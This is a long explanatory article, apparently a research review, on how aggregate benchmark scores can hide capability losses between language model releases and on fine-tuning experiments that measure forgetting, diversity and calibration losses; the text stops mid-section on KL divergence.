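# Capability losses in newer AI models that benchmark scores do not show, and how to detect them

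## What a hidden capability loss is and why scores miss it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing amount of automated office work. Their developers replace them every few months. The new model usually scores higher than the old one on standard tests, but it may fail at some things the old one did well. A hidden capability loss is a failure of this kind that the published scores don't show. Users who relied on the old model find out only when their own work goes wrong.

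A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of raw text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually by combining instruction tuning (learning from examples of requests and good answers), preference optimisation (shifting the model towards answers that human or automated judges prefer) and reinforcement learning (rewarding results, such as a correct solution or a program that runs). During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A release is a checkpoint that they offer to users under a version name.

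Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task is an item, and the average result over all items is the aggregate score. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) criticizes the field for reporting these scores as if they were abilities. Kearns points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

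A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it well, and behaviour is what it does by default with a given prompt. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show a capability, by rewording the prompt, adding examples or training it lightly. A benchmark usually puts each item in one fixed wording, so it records behaviour, and readers infer capability from that. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives a case where that inference would be hasty. It compares successive OpenAI models on IFBench, a test of whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output. Under the strict scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Under a looser rule, which tidies the surface formatting of the same answers before checking them, the difference was 0.04 points, so nearly all of the decline was in exact formatting. The decline would still break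 a product whose software reads the output automatically, but the scores do not settle whether Sol could meet the strict rule under a better prompt. The same question arose in the 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had become worse at recognising prime numbers.

Published scores can fail to show either kind of loss because gains elsewhere in the benchmark offset it, because the test items for that ability are too easy or too hard to reveal it, or because no benchmark covers that ability.

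### Gains minus losses

Take a benchmark of 1,000 items. The old model answers 700 correctly. The new model answers 100 items that the old one got wrong, and fails 80 that the old one got right. The change in the aggregate score is gains minus losses:

100 − 80 = 20 items, or +2 percentage points.

The developer reports a rise from 70% to 72%, as it would if the new model had gained 20 items and lost none. But someone who depended on the old model will find that the new one fails 80 items the old one got right, more than a tenth of its correct answers.

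A lost item is one that the old model answered correctly and the new model answers wrongly, so the number of losses cannot exceed the old model's correct answers or the new model's wrong ones. On a 1,000-item benchmark, a rise from 70% to 72% can hide at most 280 losses, the number of items the new model gets wrong. A rise from 95% to 97% can hide at most 30. High scores leave less room for gains to cancel out losses, but they have a different problem, discussed below.

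The example treats each answer as fixed, but a real model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A negative flip, meaning an item that the old model answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly, can therefore happen by chance. A more careful measure is the pass probability, the chance that a model answers an item correctly on one attempt, which testers estimate by asking repeatedly. The aggregate change is then the average change in pass probability, so rises and falls still cancel. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, notes that at least three patterns fit the same two-point gain: a slight improvement on every item, a large improvement on a few, or improvements on some items and declines on others. Cacioli found the mixed pattern, as did Xu and Wu, when they repeated the questions often enough to tell real changes from noise.

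Better statistics on the aggregate score do not reveal these losses. An error bar around "+2 points" helps a reader judge whether the average really moved, but the average can rise by two points, with high confidence, while results on hundreds of individual items change in opposite directions.

Averaging also happens more than once, first across the items in a benchmark and then across benchmarks. If nine benchmarks rise by two points each and a tenth falls by eight, the overall average rises by one. Gains in some subject areas of a single benchmark can hide a loss in another in the same way. *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues) broke down results for 2024 models by subcategory and found that for some whole subcategories, an update in the Claude, GPT or Llama family had brought more regress than progress.

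### Items with no headroom

If the old model always failed a benchmark item, the new model cannot do worse on it, so the item cannot show a loss. An item can also be so easy that a model still passes it after losing much of the skill it tests. Both kinds of item lack headroom, the room a result needs to move.

Items that models almost always or almost never solve are common in well-known benchmarks. Before their main study, Xu and Wu drew 30 random items from each of eleven public benchmarks and put every item ten times to each of three recent GPT models. They counted the items that at least one of the models answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. There were only 2 such items out of 30 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. There were 8 each on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval, an older test of instruction following, and 21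 on a collection of hard olympiad problems. Thirty items give only a rough estimate, and the count leaves out any item that one model always solves and another never does. But Cacioli found the same pattern in much smaller models. Of 2,000 MMLU-Pro items, 52% were at the floor or the ceiling for a pair of Llama versions and 67% for a pair of Qwen versions, and the detailed analysis excluded them.

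When this happens to a whole benchmark near the top of its range, researchers call the benchmark saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the loss of reliable power to tell the best models apart. They divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best score by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, giving a ratio R, and compute an index

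S = exp(−R²),

which approaches 1 as the leaders crowd together. On this measure 29 of 60 benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones showed more of it.

The exact count of saturated benchmarks should be read with some caution because it depends on how score uncertainty is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n items as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 1,000-item test and the fifth-best scores 90%. With their adjustment, the saturation index is about 0.93, which counts as "very high". With the full 1,000 items, it is about 0.09, which counts as low. In their sensitivity check, switching to the full item count barely changed the ranking of benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92) but left only 18% of them in the same category. The claim that older benchmarks are more saturated than newer ones is therefore better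 supported than the claim that half of benchmarks are saturated.

A saturated benchmark can still reveal a large capability loss, such as a new model scoring 60% where every recent model scores 95%. But it cannot detect a partial decline in a skill when its questions are easy enough that the weakened model still answers them correctly.

### Abilities that no benchmark reaches

Suppose a loss affects a share q of what people use a model for, and a tester draws n cases at random from real use. Each draw misses the affected kind with probability 1 − q. The chance that the whole test contains no affected case is therefore

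(1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of use affected (q) | n = 300 | n = 1,000 | n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

If a loss affects a fraction q of requests, a tester needs about 3/q randomly drawn tests to have a 95% chance of including even one affected case. A set of 300 tests will probably reveal a loss that affects one request in a hundred, but probably not one that affects one in a thousand. In a service that handles ten million requests a day, the rarer loss would still affect about ten thousand of them.

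Even a test that includes affected cases can fail to reveal the loss. If 1% of cases are affected (q = 1%), a 300-item test contains about three of them. If the old model passed all three and the new model fails all three, the overall score drops by one point. The standard error of a score near 70% on 300 items is about 2.6 points, so the drop would look like noise unless someone examined those three answers together.

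All of this assumes that benchmark items are drawn at random from real use, which is seldom true. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and even those sampled from a set of tasks that the builders had defined, which may not resemble what users ask. 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was at hand, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators and uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from AIME problems would reveal little about whether a model had become worse at handling large numbers.

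The rate of affected cases in a benchmark may be far below q. If the rate is zero, the chance of missing the loss is 100%, and adding items of the same kind doesn't help. The rate can also be above q, because a builder who deliberately collects rare and difficult cases will find a loss among them sooner than random sampling would. Real benchmarks therefore do worse than the table in some areas and better in others, and nobody chose those areas with capability losses in mind.

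Several attempts to map benchmarks onto actual use show some of the gaps. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 public benchmarks to the 41 general work activities in O\*NET, the United States government's database of occupations. The benchmarks cover 24 of these activities. Many of the other 17 are physical activities that hardly concern a text model, but some are managerial. Coverage is also weak for some of the 24. "Developing Objectives and Strategies" has two benchmarks, one of which is a bar exam, and many of the 21 listed under caring for others are versions of MMLU, a general knowledge quiz.

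*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) uses finer categories, with 143 small benchmarks that each represent one detailed work activity. The activities its method retrieved account for 27.4% of all use of Anthropic's Claude. Similar activities partly cover some of the gaps: tutoring struggling students is missing, for instance, but preparing teaching materials is included. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) finds that climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while people ask broader, more practical questions and want structured explanations.

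Even a test built from real conversations covers some concepts poorly. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) identifies concepts in a model's internal activity and scores how well a benchmark covers each one. For conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models, step-by-step mathematics was among the best-covered concepts, while discussion of factual accuracy and consistency was among the worst.

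### Why one number cannot show a loss against the trend

Individual benchmarks saturate, and few models take all of them, so several groups combine many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes and updates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model m gets one capability number, C. Each benchmark b gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which sets how fast scores climb as capability rises. The predicted score is

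score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose capability C rises from 1.0 to 1.5 between two releases. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the predicted score rises from 73% to 82%. On a harder one with difficulty 2 and the same slope, it rises from 27% to 38%. The prediction rises on every benchmark with a positive slope because C is the only number that describes the model. Now suppose the new model's actual score on the easier benchmark fell to 68%. The formula has no term for a specific loss, so the fit treats the 14-point shortfall as error and, if most other scores rose, lowers C only slightly.

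Item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that analyzes single items instead of whole benchmarks, has the same property when it gives each model a single ability value. Xu and Wu point out that in an earlier study of 18 GPT models, this meant the estimated shifts between any two models all had to have the same sign. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also reports, from 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks, that the estimation tools able to handle large benchmarks can give unreliable results about items and rankings when the set of models is small or unevenly spread.

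Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that a single number can capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose this approach for simplicity. They also examine their formula's prediction errors, which do show specific strengths and weaknesses. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on a visual geography one. Epoch AI now computes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Separate indices help when a loss covers a whole field that has one, but they don't make up for missing scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so two successive releases can be placed on the same scale without having been tested on the same benchmarks.

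### How many abilities the scores contain, and whether they measure what they claim

Recent studies find that one underlying dimension explains much, but not all, of the variation in benchmark scores, so a single index loses some information. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026 and found that one dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and took this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests and found that the main dimension accounted for about half of the variation. A second, much weaker dimension separated out models that do well at agentic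 tasks but less well at vision and advanced mathematics, and these were mostly Claude models.

Other studies have found more dimensions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) recovers eight from 60 models and 44 benchmarks, according to Zhu's summary, and an earlier study found three. The counts differ partly because the studies use different rules for deciding when a dimension is real. Zhu keeps a dimension only if it explains more of the variation than random numbers in a table of the same shape would. With 96 models, a second dimension had to explain about 13% of the variation to pass, and it explained just under 8%. Yet when Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the others, three dimensions did better than a plain average. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the share of variation explained rose from 77% to 81%. This advantage held for the linear prediction methods,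 which fitted best, but reversed for tree-based ones. So there is some useful structure beyond the main dimension, even though it is too weak to pass Zhu's strict test.

It is also somewhat unclear what the dominant dimension represents. Kearns argues that in older data it is largely a proxy for model size. In Zhu's more recent data, release date accounts for half of its variation. Newer models are better at most things, and a dimension that captures this is real, but it need not correspond to a single ability inside the models.

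The number of dimensions matters less for hidden losses than it may seem. A dimension is a pattern in which many models differ in the same way. If one release becomes worse at one kind of task, that doesn't create a pattern across dozens of models, so the loss stays in the unexplained variation that all these analyses set aside. Even if one dimension explains 79% of the differences between models, every upgrade could still have losses.

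Benchmark labels can also mislead. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept rank the models alike, and whether they agree with each other more than with benchmarks for other concepts. Capability benchmarks mostly failed the second test. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, which may mean only that words like "bias" cover several things. Scoring method also mattered. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, those that used another language model as judge resembled each other more than those that shared a concept.

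One of their cases shows how a mislabelled test can conceal a loss. BBQ is a test of social bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. A new release that reasons better could therefore score higher on BBQ while its bias stayed the same or grew. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

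### What selection on benchmarks protects

During development, developers use many of the benchmarks they later report to compare training methods and choose which checkpoint to release. If a candidate does badly on one of these benchmarks, the developer can retrain it or pick another candidate. But if no benchmark tests an ability, the developer can't tell a candidate that has lost it from one that has kept it, and may release either. This selection makes losses rarer in the abilities that benchmarks test but not in others, even if nobody intends to cheat.

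How much luck is involved depends on how strongly the tested and untested abilities are correlated. Suppose the developer picks a checkpoint whose benchmark average lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of all candidates. Let ρ be the correlation, across those candidates, between the benchmark average and some untested ability. If both follow a normal distribution, the chosen checkpoint will on average lie 1.5ρ standard deviations above the mean on the untested ability. With ρ = 0.7, there is about a 7% chance that it is worse than the average candidate on that ability. Because users depend on many abilities, even a 7% chance for each can leave some of them worse than average. With ρ = 0, the chance for each ability is one half. ρ can be negative if the training that raises one ability weakens the other, and choosing the best scorer then makes a loss more likely than choosing at random.

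Epoch AI describes two pictures of progress that bear on ρ. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so a developer who raises it improves tested and untested abilities alike. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, so scores rise together only because customers want all of the abilities and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds, but gains in tested abilities carry over to untested ones only in the deep world. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view because Anthropic's heavy investment in coding did not also produce exceptional performance in advanced mathematics, but it says this evidence is weak.

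Developers test many abilities. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 evaluation reports that large developers published between 2022 and late 2025. But most of these checks use averages, which can hide problems in a small share of cases even when developers have the data to find them. Xu and Wu cite a July 2026 public statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI that, before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had concentrated on average and median usage and had missed cases where usage was much higher. He was describing how much of their quotas people used, not what the model could do, but the same check would also miss a capability loss that affected only a few users.

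### Why a higher average still counts

Benchmark scores are still useful evidence of a model's general ability. Across the 17 benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, the median rank correlation between two of them was 0.73. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and mathematics (0.68), as between those from the same category (0.79). Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79, with every pair positive. Zhu's prediction test gives the strongest evidence, since a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in a benchmark left out of that average. If we know only that a model's average has gone up, we should expect it to be better at most tasks, including many without a benchmark. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that hidden losses usually outweigh gains.

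The correlations between benchmark scores come from comparing models released over a long period. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which inflates the correlations, and that models released closer together may rank differently from one test to the next. Someone deciding whether to upgrade is comparing models released close together. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, recalls that when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores were nearly the same, and people learned how the models differed by using them.

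Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, and that the ten strongest were within about 0.2 units of one another. On a benchmark with slope 1 and a score near 50%, a difference of 0.2 units is about five percentage points, so a six-point loss specific to one kind of task would more than cancel it. The general gain over two years will outweigh most losses of this size, but the gain from one release to the next may not.

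## Training experiments: what further training takes away

To show that training caused a loss, researchers need the model from before and after the training, and a record of the training itself. Open-weight models make this possible because anyone can download their weights. A team can train such a model further on data it chooses, then give both versions the same tests. Researchers call the loss of an ability through further training "forgetting".

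### How new training damages old abilities

A language model has no separate compartment for each of its abilities. The same weights help it answer a legal question, translate Swahili and write a program. Instruction tuning changes those weights in small steps. At each step the model reads a prompt x and works through an example answer y, giving a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then computes the loss

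L = −Σ log p(next token of y | x and the earlier tokens of y),

which is large when the model gave the example answer a low probability. It works out which small change to each weight would reduce L, and makes those changes.

New training can overwrite old abilities because the formula for L includes only the prompt and the example. A change that makes legal answers more probable can lower L equally well whether or not it damages the model's Swahili. Later steps won't repair the damage unless the data contain some Swahili or something close to it.

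Further training can also make a model treat every prompt as part of the new task, even when the training overwrites little of what the model had learned. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports this in models given extra training on program code. Asked who was president of the United States, such a model might reply and then go on to write code, often with answers embedded in it. Examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

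Mixing old data into the new training partly protects old abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting, and that penalizing changes to the model's predictions on that data worked better than training on it again. Some forgetting remained because a model of limited size can't fit everything, and the amount also depended on how the training program adjusted the weights.

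In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses a small simulation to show why this can cause less forgetting than training on outside examples. The simulation represents a model as a curve with two humps, a large one for old knowledge and a small one for its first attempts at a new task. Training on outside examples stretched the small hump towards the target and drew probability away from the large one, whose overlap with the old knowledge fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning moved the small hump to the target and left the large one mostly intact. However, reinforcement learning caused more forgetting than outside examples when the curve had only one hump, and it also caused forgetting when the target was far away. Its advantage therefore depends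 on the model already producing something close to the desired answers.

In real models, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) harmed performance on other tasks much more than reinforcement learning did. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Supervised fine-tuning raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering that average. When the model was instead fine-tuned on an arithmetic puzzle, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero. After reinforcement learning on the puzzle, it was 42.0%.

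### Losses by kind of ability

Most studies of forgetting have measured facts and correct answers. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, tested a wider range, which they sorted into three groups:

- **Can** covers what the model is able to do under ideal prompting, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and working in other languages.
- **Will** covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it includes, and how long its answers are.
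- **How** covers execution, such as following instructions, producing valid formats, using tools, and keeping to earlier commitments in a conversation.

The first two groups correspond closely to the distinction between capability and behaviour. The third mixes them, since a model that produces an invalid table may be unable to make a valid one, or may be able to but no longer usually does.

The researchers took seven released models (three Qwen, two Llama and two Gemma, with 4 to 80 billion weights) and trained each on legal data and, separately, on medical data. The instruction-tuning set had 60,000 examples, half from the domain and half general. The preference set had 126,000 pairs, 40% from the domain. The models' developers had already instruction-tuned all seven, so the experiment resembles a company adapting another developer's model more than a developer building its own.

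For preference optimisation they used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training case has a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻) ] ),

where p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, β sets the strength of the preference signal, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. The model only has to favour y⁺ over y⁻ more than the original did, and the pressure fades once it does so clearly. Instruction tuning keeps pushing towards the exact wording of the example.

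Thede and colleagues report changes relative to the original score, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as −10%. For legal instruction tuning, the averages by model family included:

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of the expected content | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

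After legal training, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model's scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, and by 0.7% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Its score for multilingual robustness, which combines school mathematics in ten languages with reading questions in six, fell by 16.4%. A drop of that size would take a score of 80% down to about 67%. A company that tested only knowledge and instruction following would have missed the loss. The model's score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, changed by less than 1% under every training recipe, so the company would also have gained little on public tests of legal skill.

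Some of the falls in the table are not losses. A law firm, for example, may want shorter answers without emojis, and Thede and colleagues say that such changes should be judged by how the model will be used. One of their largest falls is especially hard to interpret. They cut the ends off long prompts, removing the question, and counted how often models still tried to respond. Gemma's rate fell by 54.9% after instruction tuning, but a model that declines to answer a missing question may be behaving sensibly. The multilingual losses are harder to excuse, as are the losses in keeping commitments across a conversation (−16.6% for Llama).

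Instruction tuning did much more damage than DPO. In the main experiment, DPO also used a fifth of the learning rate (the size of each weight change), which might have explained the difference. A second comparison used the same number of examples, domain mix, learning rate and batch size for both methods. Performance fell by about 2.5% on average with DPO and by as much as 12.7% with instruction tuning. This is good evidence that the training method matters, but the example answers may have been part of the problem. On AskDocs, a set of medical questions, an AI judge preferred the instruction-tuned models to the originals in only 9% to 42% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be imitation of short, mediocre examples.

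Neither using a larger model nor adding general data reliably protected against forgetting. Smaller models clearly lost more than larger ones on only one of the abilities tested, correct citation. Removing the general examples from the legal data helped some abilities and hurt others. This seems to conflict with the strong benefit of replay in *Forgetting in Language Models*, but general instruction examples are fewer and less varied than pretraining data. Two ways of limiting the change to the model, averaging the new weights with the old and training only a small set of added weights, reduced forgetting but also reduced the legal gains.

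### Counting lost answers one by one

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training, mostly well-known public releases, on twelve benchmarks covering close to a hundred subject areas. For each item, they recorded whether the answer went from right to wrong (a negative flip) or from wrong to right. They argue that the two counts should stay separate because a newly correct answer about one president does not make up for a newly wrong answer about another.

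Most of their items are multiple-choice, and a model that guesses will flip some answers by luck. Their correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. Call its accuracy a, and the share of items on which it guesses g. Every wrong answer is a failed guess, and guesses fail with probability (k − 1)/k, so

1 − a = g(k − 1)/k.

The share of items it gets right by luck is g/k, which gives

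x = (1 − a)/(k − 1).

A lucky answer becomes a negative flip if the later model gets the item wrong. Assuming that the two events are independent, the expected share of such flips is

F_chance = x_before × (1 − a_after),

and they subtract this from the observed share.

On a four-option test, accuracy might fall from 80% to 70%, with 10% of items flipping from right to wrong. Before training, x = 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Chance flips are 6.7% × 0.30 = 2%, so corrected forgetting is 8%. The paper illustrates its formula with the same numbers but gives "about 6%", which does not follow from the formula.

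A more serious problem is that the formula assumes independence. Suppose a model scores 70% on such a test both times and its knowledge has not changed. It knows 60% of the answers and guesses on the other 40%, getting 10% of all items right by luck. If its second guesses are independent of its first, it will miss three quarters of those lucky items, so 7.5% of all items flip from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 10% × 0.30 = 3%, leaving 4.5% as apparent forgetting. Real models often repeat their guesses, which makes the error smaller. As a rough check, INTELLECT-2 showed 1.3% forgetting, and it differs so little from its starting model that Harmon and colleagues suspect its training left it largely unchanged. The leftover noise therefore seems small for a strong model, but it could be larger for weak models, which guess more.

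These are some of their corrected results, as percentages of items:

| Starting model and further training | Lost, all areas | Gained, all areas | Lost, "culture" | Lost, "knowledge" | Lost, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction tuning | 6.7 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning training (QwQ) | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
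| Qwen2.5 7B, more pretraining on code | 7.6 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, light reasoning training (s1.1) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths training (OpenMath2) | 28.8 | 4.2 | 49.9 | 33.8 | 17.1 |

In the first row, gains clearly hide losses. Instruction tuning changed the Llama model's average score by less than a point, although about a tenth of the items went from right to wrong and about a tenth from wrong to right. The guessing correction cannot have made the losses and gains nearly equal, because it subtracts the same amount from both.

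Losses are concentrated in the categories that Harmon and colleagues call culture and knowledge, but this does not show that training erodes cultural knowledge in general. The culture category consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. The knowledge category includes an object-counting task and a reading test as well as general facts. History, law, politics and world religions are in a separate category, liberal arts, where the instruction-tuned Llama lost only 7.6%.

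Some of the lost answers also reflect a change in behaviour. Training on mathematics is very unlikely to have made OpenMath2 so much worse at mathematics. When Harmon and colleagues read the answers of models trained on code reasoning, they found that some gave a number where the test required a letter, and others put the answer inside a program. They note that their measure can count knowledge as forgotten when the test failed to elicit it.

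### Why older studies found more forgetting

Harmon and colleagues list earlier studies of language models, most of which report high forgetting. One found a drop of around 10% on MMLU. Harmon and colleagues themselves found low to moderate forgetting in widely used models, with a few exceptions.

Differences in training may explain why the older results differ from the newer ones. Many of the older experiments come from research on continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another, often without revisiting earlier ones. Developers of widely used models mix many kinds of data. The exceptions support this explanation. OpenThinker3, trained on a broad mix of reasoning data, lost 8.4% of items, while a code-reasoning model of the same size, also trained from Qwen2.5, lost 17.7%. Chen and colleagues produced severe losses by fine-tuning on a single task, so the older results still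 hold for that kind of training.

The choice of prompt also affects how much loss a study measures. Harmon and colleagues saw much more forgetting in code-trained base models when they used a plain chat prompt than when they included worked examples, so a study with one fixed prompt can overstate the loss. Another likely reason is that developers can discard checkpoints that do badly on the benchmarks they watch, while researchers running an experiment report whatever their training produces.

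The growing use of reinforcement learning may also help limit losses. *CFA* (2026) mainly studied models that process images, but it also used reinforcement learning to train four text-only models on single tasks. The text-only models' largest drop on any benchmark was 7.2%, and their averages moved by less than a point. The image models lost far more. Small losses at the end of training don't rule out abilities that appeared and then disappeared during it. The tasks were also narrow, and the tests were familiar benchmarks such as MMLU. Thede and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three models on legal data. Average losses were about 4%, but Llama lost more in instruction following and valid formatting.

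### Losses of variety and calibration

Since 2022 researchers have used the term "alignment tax" for abilities that a model loses when post-training makes it more helpful and better behaved. On tests with one right answer, the loss now looks modest for most widely used models, but these tests don't measure how varied a model's answers are. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) gave open-ended requests to Llama-3-8B before and after post-training and counted the different meanings among repeated answers. The base model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse. However, another model rated the post-trained model's answers 5.95 times as high for quality, so few users would prefer the base model for everyday work.

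Lost variety can be a loss of capability when a user is willing to try many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Further training can improve a model's results on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. For example, a base model with a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt would solve 99.4% of them, on average, if given a hundred attempts at each. A trained model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest would do much better on the first attempt, but would still solve only 60% after a hundred. Real differences are less extreme, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites two 2025 studies with this pattern. In one, supervised fine-tuning improved results on the first attempt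 and worsened them over many. In the other, base models overtook versions trained by reinforcement learning when both had a large number of attempts. The paper also cites evidence that raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, cannot restore the variety that training has removed.

Whether further training reduces variety depends on how variety is measured. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) collects studies whose results seem to conflict for this reason. In one, preference-tuned models wrote programs that looked more alike but did a wider range of valid things, mainly because more of the programs worked. In another, post-trained models gave similar answers each time, but each answer was longer and included more viewpoints. That change may help a user who reads one answer, but it hurts someone collecting a hundred story ideas.

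Researchers disagree about the cause. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in AI-written stories to preference data rather than pretraining. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that answers already converge strongly after instruction tuning, before any preference training. It also finds that base models give similar answers under certain prompts, and concludes that post-training amplifies an existing tendency. Both could be right, since the tendency to converge can begin in pretraining while the particular names that recur come from later data. But if the second paper is right, returning to a base model would restore less variety than the comparisons suggest.

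A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Training a model to answer correctly can damage its calibration while raising its benchmark score. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, on questions where A is right 70% of the time and B the other 30%. If it picks answers at those rates, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If training teaches it to always choose A, its accuracy rises by 12 points to 70%, but its confidence rises to nearly 100%. People who used its probabilities to decide which answers to check can no longer rely on them.

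Direct evidence that further training worsens calibration in current models is more limited than the evidence on variety. CapTrack counts how often a model hedges, which doesn't show whether its doubts are justified. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) comes closer, because it tested how much probability models gave to the choices people made in behavioural experiments, a measure that penalises misplaced confidence. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and the gap widened over successive Qwen generations even as the base models improved. But the average differences were small, and predicting people's choices is a different task from judging one's own answers, so the result is compatible with worse calibration but doesn't establish it.

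### Does drift on the new task predict forgetting?

A developer cannot test every old ability after every training run, so a warning sign measurable on the new task alone would be valuable. One candidate is KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y)/π(y)],

where π₀ is the original model, π the new one, and the sum runs over possible answers y. Suppose a question has two equally good answers and the original model picks each half the time. A new version that picks them 60% and 40% of the time has a divergence of 0.02. One that picks them 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.51. Both are always right, so accuracy can't tell them apart.

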